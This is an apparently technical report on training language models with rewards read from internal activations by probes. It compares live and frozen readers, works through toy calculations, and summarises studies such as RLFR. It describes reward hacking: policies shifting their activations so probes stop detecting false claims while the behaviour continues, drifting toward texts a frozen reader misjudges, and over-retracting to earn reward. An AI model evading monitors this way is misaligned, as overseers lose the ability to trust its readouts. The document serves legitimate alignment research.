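# Frozen Concept Readers and Live Readouts as Training Rewards

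## What it means to reward a model for a concept read from a network

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, to make high-reward answers more likely. Most scoring procedures use only the finished answer, such as by running code through a test suite or having a second language model grade an essay. Some researchers now instead run the answer through a neural network, use the numbers it computes along the way to estimate whether a concept such as "this claim is false" is present, and turn the estimate into a reward or penalty.

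The concept can be read from the model being trained (the policy), a copy of the policy saved before training, or another model. The choice matters because training changes the policy's weights, which can change the reading of the same sentence. When the concept is read from the policy itself, a better score may mean that the policy has stopped making false claims, or that it still makes the same ones and the detector no longer registers them.

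### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes this as z = f_θ(x), where f_θ is a network with weights θ, x is the input, and z is the activation, a vector with d entries. Single entries rarely mean much, but the position of the whole vector often does. For example, activations for true statements tend to lie in a different region from activations for false ones, so a flat boundary separates most of the true from most of the false.

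Such a boundary separates statements by a property that only approximates truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), summing up earlier work, defines this property as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. On that definition, a falsehood that most of the training text repeats would count as true. The encoding is fairly robust for common, simple facts and less so elsewhere, and negating a statement can shift the directions that carry the encoding.

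A probe is a small classifier that separates activations where a concept is present from those where it is absent. The simplest kind computes s = w·z + b, where z is the activation, w is a direction in activation space and b is an offset. A high s counts as evidence that the concept is present. To fit a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the network, store the activations at some layer, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two classes. The network's own weights do not change. Fitting does not take much data. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fitted harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. They gave every token the label of the answer it came from, so the word "the" in a harmful answer counted as a harmful example. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation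 with the concept minus the average without it.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC does not show what the probe has learned to detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations predict that a model's answer will be correct. Simple surface cues already predict this, since long and low-confidence solutions are wrong more often. When the baseline included both these cues and question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions, though they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A probe that has partly learned to detect hard questions may be good enough for monitoring, but it is more worrying as a reward because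 training optimizes for whatever the probe measures.

The network and the probe together make up the reader, and the number that the reader returns for a concept is the readout.

### A model penalised for false claims

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write short biographies and rewards it for including more facts. The easiest way to earn more reward is to invent facts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a similar environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their reward combined the number of facts, the proportion that were true and a quality score, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could still gain reward by adding facts at the expense of truth. In the running example, the developer responds by adding a probe for false claims, whose readout counts against the reward.

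Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe of this kind in *Features as Rewards*. They had a stronger model pick out the checkable claims in a model's long answers and grade each one using web search. They then fitted one probe to locate claims and another to predict the grades, and the second reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims. One of the false claims their pipeline caught credited Babe Ruth with twelve World Series titles, when he won seven. Their training reward came from two further probes, which grade the policy's corrections and retractions of its own claims, but the running example keeps only the plain penalty.

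Let r be the reward for detail, s the readout for "contains a false claim", and λ a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The policy's reward is then

r′ = r − λs.

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly compares several answers to the same prompt; Wong and colleagues sampled sixteen per prompt. This example uses two answers and invented numbers. One biography of Ruth contains ten facts, including the twelve titles, and earns r = 1.0 with a readout of 0.9. The other contains eight facts, all true, and earns r = 0.8 with a readout of 0.1. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the readout gives rewards of 0.55 and 0.75, with an average of 0.65. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of the above-average answer more probable and those of the below-average answer less probable. Without the penalty, the first biography would have the higher reward, and the update would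 favour the twelve titles.

Only differences within the group count, so a probe that gives every answer nearly the same score contributes nothing, however accurate it is on its validation data. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* when they trained a model to write practice tasks for other models. They began measuring how much the reward varied across the starting policy's outputs before choosing a probe.

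Suppose that, several hundred updates later, the reader returns 0.1 for the biography with the twelve titles, though its wording hasn't changed. Its reward rises to 0.95, which is higher than the honest answer's. The reward calculation can't distinguish a readout that fell because the claim was removed from one that fell because the same text is read differently.

### Why anyone would take the reward from inside

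The most obvious reason to use a probe as a reward is to save money. Checking open-ended text means extracting each claim and searching for evidence, for every answer sampled in training. Prasad and colleagues estimated that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,064, while computing the probe rewards cost roughly $3,818. The problem was worse for Wolf and colleagues, whose reward depended on how often another model could solve a generated task. In software engineering, a single attempt can take tens of minutes. They replaced those attempts with a probe that needs only one forward pass (one run of the text through a network).

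The other reason is that a network may represent facts that its answers do not state. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues in which models encoded more correct facts than they expressed, and sometimes ranked the right answer highest internally yet systematically failed to produce it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) locates much of the signal at the tokens that give the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The comparison most relevant to rewards comes from Prasad and colleagues, who sampled 256 candidate corrections for each false claim from the untrained Gemma-3-12B-IT. They picked the best candidate in two ways, once with probes on the model's activations and once by asking the same model to grade its corrections from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly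 15 percentage points more often, although the probes had been trained on an outside grader's labels and the model graded without them.

It is uncertain how far this generalises. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* also finds that truthfulness probes generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested earlier findings on more realistic data and confirmed them only in part; generalising to model-generated text remained hard. This is a problem for training rewards, which have to score the policy's own text. Fitting the probe on a model's own graded answers, as Prasad and colleagues did, partly addresses this, but the expensive grader must still be run once.

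### Three choices that define a design

Fel and colleagues note that a probe can read activations from the current policy, a frozen copy of its initial weights, or a separate model that processes the text. A live reader uses the policy's current weights, so it changes whenever the policy does. With a frozen copy, the developer feeds the finished biography into the copy as plain text and probes the copy's activations. This requires an extra forward pass, which often adds little compute. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to mark exam answers and report that reading from a frozen copy added about 2 seconds to a 12-second training step. Many training runs already keep such a copy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard reference model, typically a snapshot from just before reinforcement learning, which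 the algorithm uses to keep the policy from straying too far from its starting point.

A gradient specifies how to change each weight to raise or lower some quantity. With a live reader, the readout for a fixed biography is a function of the policy's weights, so the training algorithm can differentiate it and directly change how the policy represents that text. A score used this way is attached. If the algorithm instead treats the readout as a plain number, as in the arithmetic above, the score is detached (programmers call the operation a stop-gradient). This choice exists only for live readers, because a saved copy or another model receives only discrete tokens from the policy, and an ordinary gradient does not pass through those. Detaching a score does not freeze the reader, as Fel and colleagues point out, because the activations still shift with every update to the policy.

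Some researchers update the reader during training. Libon and colleagues compare probes that they hold fixed, probes that they keep training after every policy update, and probes that they refit from scratch each time. Wolf and colleagues tried a variant that keeps the network frozen but retrains the probe on tasks that it had scored highly and that had then failed the real test.

The published designs combine these choices quite differently.

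| Design | Network that the probe reads | Gradient through the score | Probe during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, probe penalty | current policy | no | fixed |
| Libon and colleagues, "frozen" | current policy | yes | fixed |
| Libon and colleagues, continuously updated | current policy | yes | refitted after each policy update |
| Prasad and colleagues | copy of the starting policy | no | fixed |
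| Wolf and colleagues, main design | copy of the starting policy | no | fixed |
| Wu and colleagues | copy saved before reinforcement learning | no | fixed readout of the model's mark probabilities |
| Fel and colleagues, one reward-hacking run | separate, larger model | no | fixed |

### Two meanings of "frozen probe"

In the table, the "frozen" design of Libon and colleagues and the design of Wu and colleagues have almost nothing in common, yet both papers use the word "frozen" of their probes. Libon and colleagues hold the probe's parameters fixed while the network underneath it trains. Wu and colleagues speak of a frozen posterior probe and mean that a frozen copy of the whole network supplies the reading. (Their probe is also not a classifier on activations. They append the opening of a final verdict to the partly written reasoning and take the probabilities that the frozen model assigns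 to each possible mark.)

The ambiguity can mislead anyone who reads only abstracts. Libon and colleagues conclude that probes which do not update during training make an easily exploitable objective. In their experiments, the policy moved its activations across the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continued. They used a live reader with a fixed probe and an attached score. If the reader's network also stays fixed, the reward depends on the generated text and not on the policy's changing internals, as Wolf and colleagues observe of their own design, so the policy cannot exploit it by shifting its own activations. Libon and colleagues did not test whether such a reader fails in some other way.

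In this report, a "frozen reader" is one whose network and probe both stay fixed throughout training. A fixed probe on a changing network is a live reader, regardless of the term used in the original paper.

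## How training can change the text or change the reading

With a live reader, both the biographies and their readings depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient of the expected penalty has one term that changes the text and another that changes the reading. Detaching the score removes the second term, but the first can still change the reading as a side effect.

### The penalty as a function of the weights

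Fel and colleagues define the penalty for an answer of any length. The policy π_θ, with weights θ, receives a prompt x and writes an answer τ = (y_1, …, y_T), where y_t is the token at position t. A reader with weights φ processes the prompt and the answer up to position t and computes the activation z_t = f_φ(x, y_≤t). The probe g turns that activation into a score s_t = g(z_t), here the readout for "contains a false claim" at that token. A function ρ converts the score into a cost that is never negative. One simple choice is ρ(s) = max(0, s), which charges nothing for scores below zero. A discount γ, greater than 0 and at most 1, gives later tokens less weight. The expected cost is

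ω(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ(s_t) ],

where E averages over prompts and over the answers that the policy samples. The developer adds λω to the training loss. In reinforcement learning this amounts to subtracting λ times the cost from each answer's reward, as in r′ = r − λs.

A developer can replace the sum over tokens with a mean, which limits the concept's average strength, or a maximum, which limits its peak strength. Fel and colleagues note that this choice affects how easily the policy can evade the reader.

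Only φ depends on the choice of reader. For a live reader, φ = θ. For a copy of the starting policy, φ = θ_0, the weights before training. For a separate model, φ is a set of unrelated weights.

### Where the two terms come from

For a live reader, θ appears twice in ω, once in the odds that the policy writes a given answer and once in the cost of that answer. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general rule for differentiating an average of this kind. Take a single prompt and write C_θ(τ) for the total cost of answer τ. The expected cost is a sum over every answer the policy could write:

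ω(θ) = Σ_τ π_θ(τ|x) C_θ(τ).

The product rule gives

∇ω = Σ_τ C_θ(τ) ∇π_θ(τ|x) + Σ_τ π_θ(τ|x) ∇C_θ(τ),

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. Nobody can enumerate all possible answers, so training has to estimate both sums from samples. The right-hand sum is already an average over answers drawn from the policy. The left-hand sum becomes one after the substitution ∇π = π ∇log π, which is the ordinary derivative of a logarithm rearranged. Writing out the cost in the right-hand sum then produces the formula that Fel and colleagues give:

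∇ω = E[ C_θ(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ|x) ] + E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ′(s_t) ∇s_t ].

Here ρ′ is the derivative of ρ, and ∇s_t is the gradient of the score at position t with respect to the weights, with the tokens held fixed. Training moves the weights against ∇ω to lower ω.

The left-hand expectation can be called the text term. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the answer's cost, so a step against it makes high-cost answers less likely. It requires the value of the cost but not its derivative. Schulman and colleagues point out that this kind of estimator works even when the cost is a discontinuous function of the sample or the sample is discrete. This is why reinforcement learning can use a pass or fail from a test suite as a reward.

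We can call the right-hand expectation the reading term. For a linear probe, s_t = w·z_t + b, so a step against ∇s_t changes the model's weights to move the activation z_t towards −w. The tokens are fixed in this term, which does not measure whether the sentence they spell is true.

A token cannot affect the activations at earlier positions, so the text term can leave the penalties at those positions out of that token's total. Fel and colleagues do this when they train against harmful answers. They assign token t the total G_t = Σ_k γ^k s_(t+k) instead of the penalty for the whole answer.

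Schulman and colleagues show that a programmer can obtain the whole gradient by differentiating an ordinary function. This function multiplies each log-probability by a cost, which the software treats as a constant there, and then adds the cost itself. Differentiating the log-probabilities gives the text term, and differentiating the added cost gives the reading term. In code, a stop-gradient around the added cost removes the reading term.

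### Attached, detached and frozen scores

With an attached score, training can use both a direct gradient through the score and a reward penalty. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a training run on coding tasks that uses both. A fixed probe reads layer 29 of the policy and outputs q, which is higher when the model appears to be exploiting the tests. The training program adds α·q to the loss, so gradients flow back into the activations, and also subtracts α·q from the reward. To get q, the program appends a question asking whether the response was truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", and the probe reads the activation at the final token rather than at the end of the code.

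An attached design can also drop the text term. Fel and colleagues cite Libon and colleagues as an example that keeps both terms, but the loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* contains no log-probability weighted by a cost. It averages max(0, 1 + s) over the tokens of freshly sampled answers and adds a penalty for departing from the original model on harmless prompts, and its gradient flows through the activations. The sampled answers only supply text for the probe to score. Training can still change what the policy writes, because later layers compute the next token from the activations that the loss has moved. How much the text changes depends on how much those layers use the direction that the probe reads.

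When the score from a live reader is detached, only the text term remains, so the training algorithm never computes which change to the weights would make a given false sentence score as true.

With a frozen copy, the score depends on θ only through the tokens the policy sampled, so ∇s_t is zero and again only the text term remains. In Schulman and colleagues' terms, the sampled tokens are a random variable that blocks the path from the weights to the cost.

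Fel and colleagues also train with a loss computed on the frozen starting model, whose gradient reaches the policy through the policy's token probabilities. Training with a frozen copy therefore doesn't require a single reward number for each sampled answer. The gradient still changes only what the policy is likely to write.

At the first update, the detached live reader and the frozen copy both have the weights θ_0, so their scores for each answer match, and both leave only the text term. They differ from the second update onwards because the live reader then scores its answers with weights that the first update has changed.

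### Why detaching does not freeze the reader

Suppose the score is detached, and write G for the text term and η for the step size. One update changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG. For a fixed text τ, the new score is, to first order,

s(τ; θ − ηG) ≈ s(τ; θ) − η ∇s(τ; θ)·G.

The stop-gradient kept ∇s out of G, but it does not affect the ∇s in this formula, which describes how the network's score for τ responds to any change in its weights. The score stays the same only if ∇s·G is zero, meaning that the update has no component in a direction that affects the reading. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not ensure this. The gradient of a token's log-probability flows back through every layer, including those below the probe, and updating those layers changes the activation that the probe receives.

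The report calls the resulting change representation drift. It is the probe's score on the trained policy's activations minus its score on the starting model's activations for the same text. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe lost far more accuracy when its score was attached than when it was detached.

The formula also suggests why. Under a detached score, ∇s·G can have either sign. It is positive when the weights that raise the probe's reading that a claim is false also make the policy write such claims, so suppressing the claims lowers the reading. When it is negative, the reading rises and the live reader becomes stricter. An attached score adds the reading term to the update. If higher scores are penalized more, this term changes the score of a text in the training batch in proportion to −‖∇s‖², which is never positive. The term therefore pushes down the readings of sampled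 texts, in addition to any incidental effect of the text term.

A detached live reader is not safe just because that incentive is absent. If drift makes some false claims look true to the reader, the next round of scoring penalises them less, and the text term then favours them over false claims that the reader still detects. Fel and colleagues warn that training against a reader can teach the policy to evade it, with or without a gradient through the score.

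### A policy with two adjustable numbers

A small invented example quantifies the difference. The policy writes one claim, which is false with probability p = sigmoid(a), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reader gives a false claim the score u and a true claim the score 0, so the expected penalty is p·u. At the start, a = 0 and u = 1, so the claim is false half the time and the expected penalty is 0.50. Training lowers the penalty by gradient descent with a step size of 1.

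Suppose first that the score is attached and that separate weights control a and u. The text term is u times the slope of p, or p(1 − p)u = 0.25, so a falls to −0.25 and p to 0.44. The reading term is p = 0.50, so u falls to 0.50. The penalty is now 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22, less than half its starting value, mostly because u fell, and 44% of the claims are still false.

Suppose the score is detached and the policy uses some of the same weights to recognise a false claim and to write one. Let a = u + c, with c = −1, so that a is again 0. The stop-gradient removes the reading term, but the text term of 0.25 still reaches both u and c because both feed into a. Each falls by 0.25, giving u = 0.75, c = −1.25 and a = −0.50. The probability of a false claim drops to 0.38. The live reader uses the new u, so it gives 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.28. A frozen reader still scores a false claim at 1, so it gives the true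 rate, 0.38.

The understated reading also weakens the next correction. At the second update, the frozen reader's text term is 0.38 × 0.62 × 1, or about 0.235. The live reader multiplies the same slope by 0.75, so its text term is about 0.176. After this update, 27% of claims are false under the frozen reader and 30% under the live one.

The two readers eventually lead to different rates of false claims. Under the live reader, u and c always fall by equal amounts, so u − c stays at 2 and a equals 2u − 2. As u shrinks towards zero, the correction shrinks too, and a cannot go below −2. The rate of false claims therefore settles at 0.12, where the reported penalty is zero. The frozen reader still gives a penalty of 1 for every false claim, so the rate keeps falling towards zero, though more and more slowly.

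The two cases above differ in both the gradient and whether the weights are shared, and the table separates these factors. The last column assumes the penalty is max(0, s), so training stops once u drops below zero.

| Weights behind a and u | Score | True rate of false claims after one update | Penalty reported after one update | True rate after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | attached | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
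| separate | detached, or frozen reader | 0.44 | 0.44 | towards 0 |
| shared | attached | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| shared | detached | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| shared | frozen reader | 0.38 | 0.38 | towards 0 |

With separate weights, detaching works as well as freezing because the update cannot reach u, so the drift in the detached case comes entirely from sharing weights. The third row is less expected. With shared weights, the attached score produces the fastest drop in false claims after one update, to 27%, because lowering u also lowers a. Training against the reading can therefore improve the behaviour, sometimes faster than training against the text. But the improvement stops early. After two updates the score has fallen below zero, and the rate of false claims stays at 20%. A developer who watched only the reported penalty would see the best result in the row where that penalty is furthest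 from the truth relative to its size.

### What the example leaves out

The toy represents the reading with one number, but a real activation has thousands of entries, and this difference matters most for an attached score. A linear probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along w. The policy can change that component and keep the rest, and later layers can adjust to the change. The direction −w is also the same for every token, so one consistent shift of all activations lowers the penalty for true and false claims alike. If the algorithm compares answers within a group, this shift doesn't affect the text term, because it lowers every score by the same amount. The toy's u therefore stands for the gap between the scores of false and true claims, which is what a detached reward uses. A uniform shift can leave a probe so miscalibrated that its old threshold no longer catches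 anything, yet preserve the ranking that the reward depends on.

The drift under a detached score is also harder to predict in many dimensions. The toy model sets a = u + c, so suppressing false claims lowers u and c by the same amount. In a network, the size of ∇s·G depends on how much the computation that chooses the words overlaps with the computation that the probe reads. This overlap can't be estimated from the algebra and has to be measured in trained models.

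The toy also uses exact averages, whereas training estimates them from a few samples. Schulman and colleagues note that the estimator behind the text term tends to have higher variance than the one behind the reading term when both apply, and that its variance often grows with the number of sampled variables. An answer of several hundred tokens has several hundred sampled variables. Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's average score, reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. With a baseline of 0.5 at the toy's starting point, a sampled false claim and a sampled true claim both give the estimate 0.25, so one sample gives the exact average.

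A baseline cannot help when the samples are all alike. If 5% of a policy's claims are false, a group of sixteen contains no false claim 44% of the time. Every answer then has the same score, and the text term vanishes for that group. The same happens when every answer is false and equally penalised. The reading term still has a gradient in that case because it needs no contrast between answers. An attached score can therefore pull the reading down on prompts where the policy has not yet sampled a better answer.

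The toy's most consequential omission is the task reward, which was higher when the biography writer included extra facts, true or not. If each false claim gets a bonus of 0.2, the difference between the two biographies' rewards before the penalty, the rate of false claims still falls towards zero under a frozen reader, because its penalty of 1 outweighs the bonus. Under the detached live reader with shared weights, u stops falling at 0.2, where the penalty cancels the bonus, and 17% of claims remain false, compared with 12% without the bonus.

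With an attached score and separate weights, the outcome reverses. The reading of a false claim drops below zero at the third update, and from then on only the bonus affects the policy. By the eighth update more than half the claims are false again, and the rate keeps climbing towards 1 while the reported penalty stays at zero. The task reward can also move the reading without any penalty, because its gradient passes through the layers below the probe.

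## Scoring with a frozen copy of the policy's starting weights

A frozen reader avoids the drift described above because none of its parts depends on the policy's current weights. In each round of training, the policy samples an answer to a prompt. The training program passes the prompt and answer, as tokens, through a saved copy of the policy's starting weights and records the activations at one or more layers. A probe, fitted to that copy's activations before the run, converts them into a score. The program then combines the score with the rest of the reward and updates the policy, but not the copy or the probe.

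### A reward that depends only on the text

Write R(x, τ) for the score of answer τ to prompt x. It equals g(f_θ0(x, τ)), and neither the probe g nor the weights θ_0 change during the run. The policy's expected reward on that prompt is

J(θ) = Σ_τ π_θ(τ|x) R(x, τ).

With a frozen reader, the objective J depends on the weights θ only through the probabilities π_θ(τ|x). Suppose an update shifts the policy's activations so that the probe would score false claims as true, but doesn't change the probability of any answer. The update raises the reward under a live reader but leaves J unchanged under a frozen one, so training with the frozen reader doesn't push the policy in that direction. Two policies that write the same texts equally often get the same reward under a frozen reader, even if their activations differ. The biography that credits Babe Ruth with twelve titles gets a readout of 0.9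 both at the start of training and several hundred updates later.

The policy's own activations can still drift, but this doesn't affect the reward. The drift matters only if the developer later wants to use the old probe on the trained policy, for instance to monitor it after release.

The policy can still raise its reward by finding answers that the frozen copy misreads. To do this, it has to change what it writes, and an outside grader can check that text.

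### How RLFR trains a model to correct itself

The most detailed published example is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which Prasad and colleagues released in February 2026. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Probes find a claim that looks false in the policy's long factual answer, and a separate prompt asks the policy to reconsider it. The policy can maintain, correct or retract the claim, and it writes a short continuation that carries out its choice. The reward scores this continuation, not the original answer.

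Four probes do the work, and during training all of them read activations from the frozen starting model.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | whether a located claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | which of five outcomes a correction achieves, including a successful fix | 0.88 |
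| Retraction | which of three outcomes a retraction achieves | 0.88 |

These probes are larger than linear probes. Three of them use attention, a learned weighting of the tokens in a passage, and the localisation probe is a four-layer transformer.

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted about five million claims from about 77,000 of the untrained model's answers. It checked each claim twice with web search, and the researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. About 23% of the claims lacked support. The researchers then prompted the untrained Gemma to respond to the unsupported claims. It maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded only 15% of the corrections as successful, against 69% of the retractions. Retracting a claim is much easier because it doesn't require the right answer.

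A reward based on the probes alone would have pushed the policy towards retracting everything, and might also have rewarded vague or garbled text, since the probes had learned only to predict Gemini's verdicts. To prevent this, the researchers used the same frozen Gemma weights as a text-based judge. The judge checks that a continuation is readable, doesn't mention the fact-checking exercise, does what it claims to do, and is specific. An unreadable or badly formatted continuation earns −0.2, and one that fails any other check earns 0. Otherwise the reward is the relevant probe's estimated probability of success, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65.

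Retractions are also subject to a multiplier of 0.65 and a surcharge, which the program subtracts from the probe's score before clipping. The program adjusts the surcharge at each step by 0.2 × (r̂ − 0.4), where r̂ is the share of retractions among the policy's valid responses. If the policy retracts in 60% of its valid responses, the surcharge grows by 0.04 per step until the policy shifts back towards corrections. Because the surcharge depends on the policy's recent responses, the full reward is not quite a fixed function of the text, but it still does not depend on the policy's activations.

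For each flagged claim, the training algorithm compared 32 continuations. It also penalised the policy for diverging from a reference model. The program replaced this reference with the current policy every 192 steps but never changed the copy that supplied the readouts.

Training ran for 360 steps. The per-run results show that the policy exploited the easy option, retraction, early on. Before training, it successfully retracted about 13% of the false claims that the probes had caught and corrected 4%. By step 60, it was retracting 50% and correcting only 3%. By step 96, it was retracting 21% and correcting 10%, presumably because the surcharge had risen. At the end, it was retracting 36% and correcting 17%.

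### What the 58% fall consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. That figure is for the full system, in which the probes monitor the trained policy as it writes and interrupt it when they flag a suspicious claim. The policy drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, the majority determines whether to correct or retract it, and the reward probes pick the best response of that type. That response stays in the text, and the policy continues from there. Averaging the three training runs gives the following numbers of false claims per answer.

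| Setting | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy writing alone | 17.5 |
| Trained policy writing alone | 15.8 |
| Trained policy, with its corrections and retractions left in the text | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful responses and subtracting damage to true claims | 7.4 |

The researchers attribute the 10% fall from 17.5 to 15.8 to the policy itself. This is a side effect, since the reward scored only responses to flagged claims and never the original answer. The next drop accounts for 35 points and occurs because the policy makes fewer false claims after a correction appears in the text. Much of this drop doesn't require training. According to Goodfire's post about the work, the untrained model achieves an in-context reduction of about 25% when its own corrections are inserted in the same way. The remaining 13 points come from the repairs themselves. Counting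 all three effects, the untrained model with the probes and inserted corrections already achieves a reduction of roughly 31%.

The policy reduced its errors while making about as many checkable claims per answer, 63.4 when writing alone compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly changed by a point or less, though the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

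Training had one drawback that the headline result doesn't show, although the 7.4 in the table accounts for it. The probes wrongly flag about 0.9 true claims per answer. The untrained model maintained more than a third of these, but the trained policy, choosing from 32 drafts, maintained none. This follows from the reward rules, which never reward maintaining a claim, and freezing the reader doesn't change those rules.

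Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and later graded the results with largely the same prompts. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand, but any systematic error they missed would have affected both the reward and the measured improvement.

The probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for Gemini with web search. The $3,818 covers only the rewards, not the initial labelling of five million claims. Goodfire's post instead gives roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps and does not explain the difference.

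### Whether behaviour is easier to change than representations

In a post on Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues say that substantial optimisation against probes did not teach the model to change its representations and keep its behaviour, which is a common objection to this kind of training. They conclude that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. Their main evidence comes from using the reward probes after training to choose among 32 responses, once with activations from the starting model and once with activations from the trained policy. The success rates were essentially the same, but the comparison used a single training run.

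The conclusion doesn't follow, because the frozen design never rewarded a change of representation, however easy or hard that change was to find. The post itself points out that gradients could not flow through the probes. To compare the two routes, the researchers would have needed to run the same training with a live reader, where both routes could raise the reward, and see which one the policy took.

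The test does provide some evidence about incidental drift. The probes that flag false claims provide a second check, since at test time they read the trained policy's own activations at the same threshold of 0.7. Across the three runs, they caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after, so 360 steps of this training barely changed their readings. The learning rate was low and a penalty kept the policy close to its reference, so a longer or more aggressive run could change them more.

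The paper's more defensible claim is that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probe. The policy could have learned to write corrections that fool the frozen copy, but Gemini's grades show that successful corrections rose instead. Prasad and colleagues add that further optimisation might change this.

All seven authors work at Goodfire, and the post's page also advertises Silico, the company's platform for inspecting and modifying models. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in showing that developers can safely train on internal representations.

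### Rewarding a model for writing useful tasks

Wolf and colleagues adapted the method in June 2026 to train models that write practice tasks. Most of the team work at Vmax, and one, Connor Watts, is at Goodfire and co-wrote the RLFR paper. They wanted tasks that a particular solver model sometimes gets right, which for maths and code puzzles they define as one to three successes in eight attempts. They ran the solver on a pool of tasks that the generator wrote before training, and fitted a probe to predict which tasks fell in that range. During training, an invalid task earned −0.2 and a valid one earned the probe's raw score, read from the frozen generator.

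The probes were weak, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative examples, where guessing gives 0.5) ranging from 0.59 to 0.66. Even so, the share of code puzzles in the target band rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured these shares by running the solver again, so the gains do not depend on the probe's scores.

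A generator trained with the real solver in the loop reached only 14.0%, despite using 53,664 solver attempts, compared with the 22,592 needed to collect the probe's training data. One likely reason is that the real signal is sparse. The algorithm compared tasks in groups of four, and when 10% of tasks are in the band, about two-thirds of groups contain no in-band tasks. The probe's continuous score still ranks the tasks in those groups, even if imperfectly.

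An accurate probe can still barely rank the policy's outputs if it gives them all nearly the same score. Wolf and colleagues screened for this by measuring the variance of the reward over 512 samples from the untrained generator. Among the probes they selected, the variance ranged from 0.008 for one maths probe to 0.145 for one code probe.

Across 12 probes tested in short training runs, this variance had a correlation of 0.74 with the gain in reward. The correlation was 0.95 among the six maths probes but −0.20 among the six code probes, which all had fairly high variance to begin with. The measure is useful for ruling out a probe that is nearly useless as a reward, but not for choosing between two reasonable ones. The test also measured only the gain in reward, which doesn't necessarily mean better tasks.

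### Errors the reader already makes

The frozen reader in the previous section's toy example recognised every false claim, but real readers miss some. Suppose that half of a policy's claims are true, 40% are false and detected by the reader, and 10% are false and missed. The readout is 0.9 for detected false claims and 0.1 for all other claims. As in the biography example, a false claim earns 0.2 extra for detail and the penalty strength is 0.5. The total reward is then −0.05 for a true claim, −0.25 for a detected false claim, and +0.15 for a missed false claim.

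Suppose the developer also charges the policy β times the KL divergence from its starting distribution, a standard measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. The distribution that maximises the reward minus this charge has a known form,

π*(τ) ∝ π_0(τ) exp(R(τ)/β),

so each kind of claim grows or shrinks according to its reward, and a smaller β allows larger changes.

| | True | False, detected | False, missed | All false claims | Average readout |
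|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.42 |
| β = 0.4 | 55% | 27% | 18% | 45% | 0.31 |
| β = 0.1 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 61% | 0.13 |

Mild optimisation makes the policy more truthful, but stronger optimisation makes it less truthful than it was at the start, even as the average readout keeps improving. The reader's score for each text stays the same, but the policy moves towards texts that the reader has always scored wrongly. This is semantic evasion, and freezing the reader does not prevent it. The task reward makes it worse by including a bonus for detail. Without that bonus, false claims that the reader misses would get the same reward as true ones, and even unlimited optimisation would leave about 17% of claims false.

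RLFR contains errors of this kind. Prasad and colleagues print an example of a correction that Gemini graded as a failure but that earned a reward of 0.785, not far below the 0.941 for a successful one. The rate of successful corrections still rose over 360 steps, which suggests that such cases did not dominate. Errors also occur at an earlier stage, when the localisation and classification probes miss a false claim. The claim then never gets a response, so training on responses can't correct it directly.

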